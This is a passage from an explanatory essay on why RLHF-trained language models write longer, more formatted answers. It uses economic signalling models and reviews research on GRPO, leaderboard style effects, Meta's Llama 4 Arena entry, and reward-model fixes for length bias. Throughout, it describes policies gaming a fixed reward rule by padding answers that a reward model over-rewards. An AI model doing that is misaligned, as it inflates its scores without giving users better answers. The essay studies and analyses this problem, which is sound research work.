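Some training methods compare answers with one another. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), subtracts the average reward of the other answers and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

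Scoring answers relative to their average looks a lot like competition. An answer can score above average only if another scores below average, and if every answer grew by 50 tokens, no answer's relative score would rise. Answers can keep getting longer while the average relative score stays at zero, just as everyone in an office can stay later without anyone getting ahead.

But the comparison doesn't cause the rise. In RLOO, the update for answer $y_i$ is proportional to its reward $r_i$ minus the average $\bar r_{-i}$ of the others. Write $\nabla$ for the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. Averaged over many samples,

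$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i - \bar r_{-i})\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_i\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)\big].$$

The subtracted term averages to zero because the other answers' rewards don't depend on $y_i$ and because the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ is zero when probabilities add up to one. On average, the policy therefore changes exactly as it would if each answer were scored alone, and the comparison only makes the updates less noisy. In a tournament between workers, by contrast, the incentive comes entirely from the comparison. Workers also have separate interests, whereas the answers in a group all come from one policy, so no competitor is worse off when one answer beats another.

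Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, has a more tournament-like effect. With $b = 0.002$, four equally good answers of 180, 190, 210 and 220 tokens earn length rewards of 0.36, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.44, which GRPO rescales to −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. With $b = 0.0002$, the rescaled scores are the same. If answers differ only in length, a tiny preference for length therefore produces the same scores as a larger one, much as a tournament gives the whole prize to the winner even when the margin is narrow. Differences in quality would increase the standard deviation and reduce the effect of length. GRPO can therefore amplify a length bias on prompts where the answers are about equally good, but the bias still has to come from the reward model.

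### Developers competing for votes

Developers, unlike policies, have rivals, and they compete directly on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users see two anonymous answers to a prompt and vote on which is better. Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses it and that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

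Votes depend partly on style. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group that ran the leaderboard, added length and formatting to the ranking formula so that a model's rating would exclude their estimated effect on votes. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold type each had coefficients of 0.031 or less.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is a larger analysis, covering 137,293 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. With other measured features held constant, an answer one standard deviation longer than its competitor had 8.3% higher odds of winning. The increase was 11.0% for bold type and 16.8% for varied vocabulary. An 8.3% increase in the odds turns an even chance into 52%, which is small for a single vote but can matter in a close ranking. Adjusting for all the features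 moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Some well-known models also move a long way on the live leaderboards.

| Model | Leaderboard | Rank on raw votes | Rank adjusted for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 6 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 16 | 10 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | Compar:IA, July 2026 | 2 | 28 |
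| GPT-5.3 | Compar:IA, July 2026 | 47 | 1 |

These shifts don't prove that the raw votes were wrong, because better models may structure their answers better, in which case adjusting for formatting removes real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their raw and adjusted rankings with seven capability benchmarks that don't rely on votes. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less with each benchmark than the raw ranking did, although none of the differences was statistically clear.

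#### Models tuned for the vote

The best-documented case of tuning for votes is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta entered an "experimental chat version" on Chatbot Arena, and it reached second place. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that it fell to fifth with style control. The leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

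*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had also tested 27 variants privately on the leaderboard before the release. Testing many variants raises the top rating even if none is better than the rest. If 27 equally good models each receive a rating with a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on the leaderboard's own data. Raising its share of the training mix from 0% to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and objected to how often the leaderboard showed its models. The experiment shows that tuning for the leaderboard improves scores, but it doesn't measure how much of the gain comes from style.

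#### A race, but perhaps not a signal

Developers meet several of the conditions for a rat race that a single policy does not. They have rivals, and they know more about their models than voters do. A developer that keeps its answers plain while others add bold type can expect to lose votes. It may then choose a reward model that favors bold type because voters do, even though it does not mistake bold type for quality.

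It remains doubtful that reward-model training meets the single-crossing condition, which requires stronger developers to find visible effort easier to produce. Bold type and extra paragraphs are no harder for a weak developer to add than for a strong one. On Compar:IA, models with higher ratings do use more formatting (a correlation of 0.60), as they would if better developers found it easier. But the ratings come from the same votes that formatting may influence. If formatting is equally easy for all developers, the contest is closer to a tournament than to a rat race.

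There is also little evidence that rivalry has forced all developers in the same direction. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* observes that recent models appear more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, which is consistent with a race. In Borisov and colleagues' benchmark, however, newer assistants were only slightly wordier than older ones. GPT-5.3 ranks 47th on Compar:IA's raw votes and first after the adjustment, so OpenAI evidently released a strong model in a style that loses votes there. An associate in a rat race would lose out by doing the equivalent, but OpenAI may earn its income from customers who care little about this leaderboard.

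### Whether the evaluator draws the right conclusions

Partners in a rat race draw correct conclusions from the hours they see, but a reward model that developers hold fixed during training keeps scoring length the same way even when the answers change. Suppose it adds 0.002 points to the score per token, but each extra token in the policy's current answers improves quality by only 0.0005 points. If the mean length rises by 100 tokens, the score rises by 0.2 points and quality by 0.05. The other 0.15 points are an error that the reward model will repeat until training ends.

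An employer in equilibrium would know that everyone was inflating the signal, and allow for it. Subtracting 100 tokens from every answer's length wouldn't stop the inflation, because only differences in score matter. The market in Holmström's model makes a similar subtraction, and managers still work hard. To remove the incentive, the reward model would have to score each additional token at its true value.

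#### How a good reward model goes wrong

In one respect, the reward model is better protected than the partners in a law firm. Under the formula for $\pi^*$, training multiplies the probabilities of two answers to a given prompt by the same factor if they have the same score, so it doesn't change the mix of good and padded answers at that score. If a reward model's scores were correct on average at every level for every prompt, they would stay correct on average at the exact optimum. In the law firm, by contrast, uncommitted lawyers can start working 2 hours, which changes what the partners can infer from 2 hours of work.

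But the scores would have to be correct for answers the starting policy rarely writes. In the length example, about 2% of answers exceed 300 tokens before training, and half do afterwards. Raters would have compared few answers that long, so a reward model could misjudge them badly and still do well on held-out comparisons. The small reward models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* made this kind of error, over-rewarding length only on answers written during training. Practical training also only approximates the optimum, so the policy has more chances to find answers that are scored too highly.

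#### Evaluators who can adjust

The employers on Freelancer.com were free to change their minds, and Cui and colleagues found that they began to give tailoring less weight in the first month after the button appeared. Employers couldn't see who had used it, and they discounted everyone's letters. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for the rest. It fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the platform before and by 29% among those who hadn't. Meanwhile, the link between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake, became 22% stronger.

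Even these employers may not have adjusted fully. In Galdin and Silbert's data from 2024, raising the proposal score by one standard deviation still helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $14.85, although the score no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job with a five-star rating. The finding about ratings comes from only 1,659 hired workers, so a weak link may remain, but employers still seem to have been paying for a signal that had lost most of its predictive value.

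Leaderboard operators have also adjusted. Compar:IA now applies its style adjustment by default. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) controlled for length in an automatic benchmark by estimating which answer the judge would prefer if both were equally long. This raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

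Developers can likewise fit a new reward model to fresh comparisons, and many training runs include several rounds of this. Within each round, though, the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes in response to it.

A fixed score also doesn't have to match what anyone believes an answer is worth. Competition forces a firm in the rat-race model to pay associates what it thinks they are worth, but a developer can choose any reward. Wang, Lin and colleagues give an example in which a policy writes a slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With $t = 1$, training on these true values raises the share of neutral answers to 23%, while training on exaggerated rewards of 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. The more accurate scores produce the worse policy because a reward model's scores are incentives as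 well as estimates.

### Rat race or gaming

| Condition | One policy and a fixed reward model | Developers competing for votes |
|---|---|---|
| The input responds to the reward | Holds, without any intent | Holds |
| Quality is hidden | Holds in part, since the policy need not know its own quality | Holds |
| The evaluator can see the input | Holds | Holds |
| The input costs better types less | No reason to expect it | Doubtful |
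| There are rivals | Fails | Holds |
| The evaluator's conclusions are correct | Fails where answers differ from those raters compared | Holds in part, since operators adjust |

Training is better described as gaming a fixed rule. The policy writes longer answers because the rule rewards them, and it would do so with no rival and no private information. The rule over-rewards most the answers that training makes common. In a rat race, extra hours are a wasteful way for a firm to learn something true about its associates, and the firm loses the best of them if it stops rewarding those hours. By contrast, a developer who over-rewards length learns nothing from the extra tokens and can stop rewarding them without losing the policy.

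Competition for votes can take away some of a developer's freedom to stop rewarding style. A developer that depends on its leaderboard rank has a commercial reason to keep rewarding style, even after measuring how little it adds.

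## Giving length less weight than the data suggest

An employer who knows that people inflate their hours can give hours less weight, and a developer can do the same with length. The right weight is hard to determine because it affects how much people inflate their hours, and so how much the employer can still learn from them.

### How much to discount

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out the best weight when people respond to it in this way. Their evaluator could be a search engine ranking websites or a bank reading credit scores, but the model also fits the partners of a law firm. Each associate has a natural level of hours, $\eta$, which they would work if nobody were counting. The partners want to know it because it reflects commitment. Associates also differ in gaming ability, $\gamma$, which covers how easily they can put in hours for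 show and how much they care to. The partners see only the total hours $x$, and estimate commitment as $bx$ plus a constant. Associates know the weight $b$ and respond to it:

$$x = \eta + m\,b\,\gamma.$$

Here $m$ is a measure of how easy it is for everyone to inflate hours, not a mean length. If $b$ is zero, nobody inflates hours, so they equal the natural level.

Suppose that $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The partners' error is then $bx - \eta = m b^2\gamma - (1-b)\eta$, and the average squared error is

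$$L(b) = (1-b)^2 + m^2 b^4.$$

With $m = 1$, the loss is $(1-b)^2 + b^4$. The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to real differences in commitment, and the second is the loss from mistaking gaming for commitment.

Naive partners collect their data before hours count for anything. At that point $x$ equals $\eta$, so a regression of commitment on hours gives a weight of 1. Once they apply this weight, associates respond and the loss is 1, the same as if the partners had ignored hours and given everyone the same estimate.

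If the partners notice the problem, they can run the regression again on new data. Under a rule with weight $b$, the regression gives

$$\hat b(b) = \frac{1}{1 + m^2b^2}.$$

A regression on data produced under a weight of 1 therefore gives a weight of 0.5. With that weight, associates inflate their hours less, which makes the hours more informative, so the next regression gives 0.8. The next two give 0.61 and 0.73. The swings shrink until the weight settles at the fixed point, 0.68, where the regression returns the weight already in use. The loss there is 0.32.

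The partners can do slightly better by choosing the weight in advance and keeping to it. The loss is smallest, at 0.29, when $b = 0.59$. An analyst studying data produced under this rule would find a slope of 0.74 and recommend giving hours more weight. The higher weight would be correct for the hours already worked, but adopting it would bring back some of the inflation, so the partners have to keep the weight below what their data suggest.

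| Ease of inflating hours | Naive rule | Fixed point | Best rule with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m = 0.5$ | weight 1, loss 0.25 | weight 0.85, loss 0.15 | weight 0.77, loss 0.14 |
| $m = 1$ | weight 1, loss 1 | weight 0.68, loss 0.32 | weight 0.59, loss 0.29 |
| $m = 2$ | weight 1, loss 4 | weight 0.50, loss 0.50 | weight 0.42, loss 0.46 |

Ignoring hours gives a loss of 1 in every row, and the naive rule does far worse than that when hours are easy to inflate. Most of the improvement comes from re-estimating the weight. Committing to a rule reduces the remaining loss by less than a tenth in these examples, though it can matter much more if the least committed associates inflate their hours the most. In one extreme such case, the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring hours, while the best rule is nearly perfect.

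#### Why it pays to underuse the data

Part of the loss at any weight comes from information that hours don't contain, and the rest comes from giving hours a weight other than the regression's. At the fixed point the partners use the regression's weight, so the whole loss of 0.32 comes from missing information.

If the partners lower the weight by 0.01 from there, associates game less and the information loss falls by about 0.006. The partners now use hours slightly wrongly, but this adds a loss of only about 0.0004, because small departures from the best use of given data do little harm. The harm grows with larger departures. At a weight of 0.59, the information loss is 0.26 and the loss from misuse is 0.03, and lowering the weight further would increase the loss from misuse by more than it reduced the information loss.

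The argument depends on differences in gaming ability. If every associate added the same ten hours, the partners could subtract ten from everyone's total and learn each person's natural level exactly. In the rat race, the committed associates who work 3.45 hours work too much, but the partners can already tell the types apart perfectly, so giving hours less weight couldn't make the partners' estimates more accurate. It helps only when people who work the same hours have inflated them by different amounts. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, describe the general pattern. As incentives to raise the observed action grow, the action becomes more informative about people's gaming ability and less informative about their natural level.

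The basic model assumes that the evaluator cares only about accuracy. An evaluator who also dislikes the effort spent on gaming should choose an even lower weight. One who wants more of the input for its own sake, or who values gaming ability, may want a higher weight. With $m = 1$ and no correlation, the best weight is above the fixed point once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the evaluator wants to know.

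A law firm may not be able to commit to the lower weight. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank with many competitors puts itself at a disadvantage if it gives credit data less weight than their predictive value warrants, so they treat the fixed point as a prediction of what a competitive market will do. A developer is in a better position, because it controls which reward model its policy is trained on. Holding the reward model fixed during training already commits the developer to a weight, but if the reward model was fitted to ordinary comparisons, that weight is the naive one.

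### Retraining the reward model

Raters usually compare answers written before any policy has trained on the reward model's scores, so the weight the reward model gives to length reflects answers that nobody has padded to get a higher score. If the developer then collects comparisons of the new policy's answers and refits the reward model, the process resembles the partners' repeated regressions.

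The equivalent of gaming ability is harder to find. A reward model needs to rank only answers to the same prompt, so it does no harm if some prompts invite more padding than others. The problem arises when some answers to a prompt are longer because they add content and others because they add filler. A trained policy also writes many answers longer than those the raters compared, and at that length another paragraph may add less value. This is a good reason to move from the naive weight toward the fixed point. The case for going below the fixed point depends more on the reader having to get through the padding.

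Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds of training directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Overoptimisation means raising the reward so far that it no longer tracks quality. They trained a policy of 410 million parameters on much smaller reward models and used a reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, the large model judged the answers, and the researchers fitted a new small reward model and trained the policy again.

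The gap between the small reward model's scores and the large model's narrowed with each round. In the first round, the large model gave negative scores to policies that had moved very far from the starting model. By the fourth round, its scores stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four, as expected from the fixed point.

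The way comparisons from different rounds were combined made a large difference, and Wolf and colleagues got the best results by fitting each reward model to the comparisons from all rounds so far. Pooling would also help the partners in the worked case. If they pooled their data after every round, the weight would go from 1 to 0.67 and then stay close to 0.68, instead of swinging. But pooling seems to have helped Wolf and colleagues mainly by providing more data. When they mixed comparisons from all rounds but kept the total number constant, the results were only slightly better than with the latest round alone.

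Restarting the policy from the original model each round also helped. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model.

Wolf and colleagues studied overoptimisation in general and did not measure length separately. The same large model judged every round, so repeated rounds could bring the small reward models closer to that judge but couldn't correct its errors. If human raters overvalue length, repeated rounds will lead the reward model to overvalue it too. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) similarly note that the approach is costly and works only if the ratings are good enough and their biases stay under control. They and others have therefore tried to change the weight on length directly.

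### Taking length out of the score

#### Two outputs instead of one

*ODIN* gives the reward model a length output and a quality output, and trains their sum to predict the raters' choices. An extra term in the training loss rewards correlation between the length output and the number of tokens, and penalises correlation between the quality output and the number of tokens. Another term stops the two outputs from relying on the same direction in the model's internal state. After fitting the reward model, the developer discards the length output and trains the policy on the quality output alone, with the aim of setting $b$ to zero.

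The correlation between quality score and length fell to −0.03. Accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, although always choosing the longer answer would have been right 66% of the time. Eight college students then compared answers from policies whose answers had similar average lengths, and they preferred the policies trained with the new reward model to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

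A successful discount on length should lower accuracy slightly. In the worked case, the best rule also fits the data it generates less well than a rule that gives length more weight would. But a repair that throws away useful information lowers accuracy too, so the drop alone isn't enough to tell whether a repair is good.

#### A curve instead of a line

A correlation of zero rules out only a straight-line relation between score and length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* fits a curve instead. A small network learns to predict the reward model's score from an answer's length alone. The reward model then trains to predict the raters' choices while making its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. The two models take turns training, switching every eight steps.

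The fitted curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and sometimes falls slightly. A single value of $b$ can't describe this shape, so a constant discount would either penalise long answers too heavily or leave most of the bias in short ones.

The next table shows how often, in percent, reward models agreed with the raters when the raters had preferred the longer answer and when they had preferred the shorter one. The results in the last three rows come from a different dataset and the Qwen2.5-7B language model.

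| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in *ODIN* | 70.1 | 86.8 | 39.3 |
| Two outputs, in *ODIN* | 69.2 | 82.4 | 45.4 |
| Ordinary, in *Bias Fitting* | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Two outputs, in *Bias Fitting* | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 |
| Fitted curve, in *Bias Fitting* | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |

The fitted curve brings the last two columns closest together while barely reducing overall accuracy. Even an unbiased reward model could produce unequal columns, because a better answer may be easier to recognise when it is also longer.

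The fitted curve also led to better answers. When the reward model chose the best of eight answers from the same starting model, the length-controlled win rate over that model was 68.3% with the ordinary reward model, 71.4% with two outputs and 72.6% with the fitted curve. When the researchers trained policies directly on pairs labeled by each reward model, the fitted curve raised the win rate from 58.6% to 62.2% and shortened the average answer from 254 tokens to 174.

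#### Corrections without retraining

A developer can also leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores afterwards. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) does this with local regression. For each answer in a batch, the method fits a straight line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest lengths the most weight. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The line's value at the answer's own length is the score expected from length alone, and the method subtracts it. Since each part of the length range gets its own line, the estimated relationship between length and score can be a curve.

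A batch usually contains answers to many different prompts, so the method also subtracts harmless differences between prompts. As a result, the ranking of answers to the same prompt may stay biased or become biased in a new way.

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal state instead. They collect the states it reaches after reading padded correct answers and after reading concise correct answers to the same questions. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction $p$, scaled to length 1, that stands for padding. They then remove this direction from the state $h$ of every new answer:

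$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p.$$

Where the final layer computes the score as $w \cdot h$, the corrected score is

$$w\cdot h' = w\cdot h - (w\cdot p)(p\cdot h).$$

The number $w\cdot p$ is the weight the reward model gives to padding, and the correction cancels it whether it is positive or negative. The sign matters because the same researchers had found that recent reward models penalise padded answers too heavily. On RewardBench 2, the correction lowered the rank correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 in the old DeBERTa model. In Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that penalise padding, it raised the correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, whereas a correction that always subtracts something for length would have made that model worse.

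Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues also had each reward model choose among 64 answers to the same prompt. On general requests, the average size of the correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate of the chosen answers improved for four of the five reward models. On both measures, the method did better than post-hoc calibration across prompts. On school mathematics, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the share of chosen answers that were correct rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The gain was small because these reward models had little ordinary length bias left.

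The direction may not work for every kind of request. For the general requests, the researchers built a new direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics.

#### Pairs that separate length from content

Changing the training data can also correct for length bias. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, took 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was the longer one. They had a language model rewrite the answers, changing either their length or their content while keeping the other fixed.

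The researchers used the first kind of rewrite to identify comparisons decided by length. In 47% of the comparisons, more than half of the rewrites reversed a reward model's choice. If shortening the preferred answer to the length of the other answer reversed the choice, the researchers labeled the other answer as better in the new training data. They also included pairs of equal length in which one answer had lost some of its content, to train the reward model to detect the difference.

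A policy trained on the resulting reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2% against a Llama 2 model, compared with 19.0% for a policy trained on the original. The new policy's answers were a little over half as long. This is the largest improvement among these studies, but the reward model's accuracy gives reason for caution. On the first version of RewardBench, its average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, and guessing would give 50%. On pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, so the reward model no longer favoured the long answer but still could not identify the better one. Nobody checked which answer was better once the lengths were equal. The policy may have improved mainly because training no longer pushed it to write more.

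Kim and colleagues also trained their own version of the reward model with two outputs, and its policy reached only 12.2%, below the ordinary reward model's policy. In *Bias Fitting*, the same method did slightly better than an ordinary reward model. Both papers propose a competing method and use different language models from the original, so neither settles how well the method works.

#### Length-controlled evaluation

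Most of these comparisons use Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, whose adjustment sets the weight on length to zero. This corrects for a judge that overvalues length, but it also understates the harm when a fix for length bias goes too far. Suppose a policy learns to leave out an exception that tenants need to know about. Its answers get shorter, and the judge scores them lower. The adjustment attributes part of that drop to length and removes it.

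The ordinary win rate is a useful check because it would show such a loss. It rose from 73.8% to 76.4% in *Bias Fitting*, when the reward model chose among eight answers, and from 28.5% to 32.6% in the study by Kim and colleagues. Both results are therefore improvements with or without the adjustment, though the second is much smaller without it. *ODIN* avoids the adjustment by comparing policies whose answers have about the same average length.

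### When length should count

Giving length no weight is rarely right either. A reward model has the full answer as input, so it doesn't have to rely on length alone, but length is still useful evidence where the content is hard to judge.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right weight depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want more detail than someone who asks what gives garlic its spice. Their reward model also has a quality output and a length output, but it keeps both. A third output reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

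$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{quality}}(x,y) + g(x)\,r_{\text{length}}(x,y).$$

Here $x$ is again a prompt and $y$ an answer, and $g(x)$ is a weight that varies with the prompt. The results below are for WebGPT, the set of comparisons in which Singhal and colleagues had found the strongest correlation between reward and length.

| Reward model | Agreement with raters | Correlation of score and length | Average answer after training |
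|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 261 tokens |
| Trained on balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 125 tokens |
| Two outputs, length discarded | 57.9% | −0.07 | 206 tokens |
| Weight depends on the question | 63.2% | −0.02 | 228 tokens |

Removing length everywhere lowered accuracy by three to four percentage points, and the flexible weight restored it. GPT-4o also compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. The policy trained with the flexible weight won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, while the one trained with length discarded won 28% and lost 31%. The flexible weight also led to shorter answers than the ordinary reward model did, so a preference for length can't explain its advantage.

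Part of the lost accuracy may not be a real loss, because if raters overvalue length, a reward model that stops doing so will agree with them less often. In preliminary experiments, Bu and colleagues found that policies exploit length only with some models and datasets, so these results may not hold elsewhere.

A flexible weight also brings back some of the incentive to pad, because extra length earns extra reward wherever $g(x)$ is high, even if it adds nothing. Even if the third output learned exactly how much length matters for each kind of question, it would have done so from answers written before the policy adapted to the reward. Frankel and Kartik's reasoning implies that the developer should then use a somewhat lower weight than the data suggest for each kind of question, with the largest reduction where padding is easiest. None of these repairs does so deliberately, because they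 are designed to remove the influence of length or to estimate its true value, without accounting for the policy's response.

#### When the user sets the length

If a user asks for at most 150 words, a reward model that ignores length can't detect whether an answer complies, and neither can one that simply scores longer answers higher. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found that ordinary reward models were right only about half the time when one answer respected a length limit and the other didn't. When they replaced the questions in their test data with the words "empty prompt", the reward models agreed with the raters about as often as before, so the scores evidently depended little on the question.

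Their remedy is to compare prompts as well as answers. The reward model scores the same answer twice, once with the original question and once with a length limit added. Adding the limit should lower the score if the answer breaks it and raise the score if the answer keeps to it. Because the answer itself doesn't change, the reward model can get both cases right only by checking the answer's length against the limit.

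To test for ordinary length bias, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair so that the better answer was longer in one version and shorter in the other. An ordinary reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct picked the better answer 55.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60.9% with two outputs and to 72.4% with the new method. When a small Qwen policy was trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the new method raised its win rate from 40.3% to 49.3%, while the average length of its answers fell by more than half.

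Learning to follow explicit limits thus seems to reduce length bias even when the prompt contains no limit, but it doesn't teach the reward model how long an answer should be in such cases. A tenant who asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit rarely specifies a word count, and the reward model's score still has to reflect whether the second hundred words of the answer are worth reading.

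## Judging output instead of effort

A developer has to decide how much weight to give length only because it can't easily tell how good an answer is. If it can check the answer directly, it can leave length out of the score. Similarly, a firm that can count what its employees produce doesn't have to judge them by their hours.

The best-known example is Safelite, an American company that replaces car windshields. In the mid-1990s it switched its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate, a payment for each windshield fitted. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) found that output per worker rose by 44% and that profits rose too. About half of the gain came from the same people fitting more windshields. Some of the rest came from a change in staff, because a piece rate attracts fast workers. The gain may not be typical, since the rise in profits suggests that hourly wages had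 suited Safelite badly.

Installing windshields suits a piece rate because the company can count the windshields, it knows who fitted each one, and fitting them is nearly the whole job. When any of these conditions fails, paying for output can do harm.

If the firm can count units but not judge them, quality may suffer. Firms that pay piece rates usually need supervisors to check the work, and the evidence on whether quality holds up is mixed. *Incentives for Lawyers* cites a study of Chinese factory workers who produced more when paid for quantity, but at lower quality. It also cites Australian research in which workers helped their colleagues less when promotion depended on individual performance. Helping was part of the job, but the firm didn't measure it.

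Law firms have trouble with all three conditions. A flaw in a contract may not show for years, several lawyers work on the same case, and partners also have to train associates and find clients. Hours are also an unusual measure in law because the firm sells them. *Incentives for Lawyers* therefore treats billable hours as output, since they bring in revenue, although they are an input for the client, who wants a sound contract. By 2012, fewer than 10% of law firms still set partners' pay purely by a formula based on billable hours and similar measures.

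### What a checker pays for

A math problem with a known answer meets the conditions about as well as a windshield does. A program can check whether the final number is right, and the right number is most of what the user wants. Headings, caveats and a confident tone add nothing to the reward. This fits the pattern Wang and colleagues found in the open models they examined, where formatting increased during preference training and stayed flat once a checker supplied the reward.

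Answers can still get longer, because a checker doesn't charge for the reasoning that leads to the answer. Suppose that after $\ell$ tokens of reasoning, a policy gets a problem right with probability

$$a(\ell) = 0.9\left(1 - e^{-\ell/1000}\right).$$

The policy succeeds 88% of the time after 3,800 tokens and 90% of the time after 8,000. If a user would give up at most two percentage points of accuracy to save the money and time that 1,000 tokens take, the user would want the policy to stop at about 3,800. But the expected reward keeps rising slowly, so training favours continuing to 8,000 tokens and beyond.

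An installer on a piece rate stops when another windshield isn't worth the extra tiredness. The installer feels that tiredness, so the company doesn't need to account for it in the contract. The policy has no similar limit unless the developer adds a penalty, and many developers of reasoning models have dropped even the KL penalty.

### Growth that comes from the training formula

Some of the lengthening has nothing to do with better reasoning. GRPO, the training method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, also divides each answer's contribution to the update by its length. If answer $y_i$ has relative score $A_i$ and length $\ell_i$, it contributes

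$$\frac{A_i}{\ell_i}\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x).$$

If two of four answers to a problem are right, each right answer gets a relative score of 1 and each wrong answer gets −1.

| Answer | Relative score | Score divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.0100 |
| Right, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0100 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 |

Training discourages the short wrong answer four times as strongly as the long one. Among right answers it favours the short one, but right answers can get only so short before they lose necessary steps, while wrong answers can keep getting longer.

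Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which removes the division by length and by the standard deviation of rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while under Dr. GRPO the growth slowed. On test problems, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in five widely used open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't contain it.

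Other experiments suggest that wrong answers are the source of the longer responses. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer responses than training on right answers alone. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to school mathematics problems from 281 tokens to 295, while right answers stayed at 212. The change is small and was measured on only 100 problems, but it is in the expected direction.

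#### Why the opposite fix can also work

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model to reason, starting from one that had only learned to continue text. At first they left out the division by length so that long correct answers would have more influence. The model learned to reason, but its answers filled up with redundant steps and circular arguments. Tang and colleagues then collected the shortest correct answer to each question, had the model identify and remove redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original model on the edited answers. When they resumed training with a checker, they divided by length to keep the answers from growing again.

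The two fixes are easier to reconcile if one looks at how accuracy varies with length. In the table, the contributions at each length cancel out, so dividing by length creates no pressure on the average length at that point. More generally, if $a(\ell)$ is the share of right answers at length $\ell$ and $\bar a$ is the share overall, the average push toward answers of that length is proportional to

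$$\frac{a(\ell) - \bar a}{\ell}.$$

The division weakens the push toward long answers when they are right more often than average, as Tang and colleagues wanted, but it also weakens the push away from them when they are wrong more often, which Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid. This is only a possible explanation, because Tang and colleagues dropped the KL penalty when they introduced the division and don't separate the effects of the two changes.

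### Whether longer reasoning is better reasoning

The right length also depends on whether extra reasoning improves the answer, and several studies from 2026 examine when it does.

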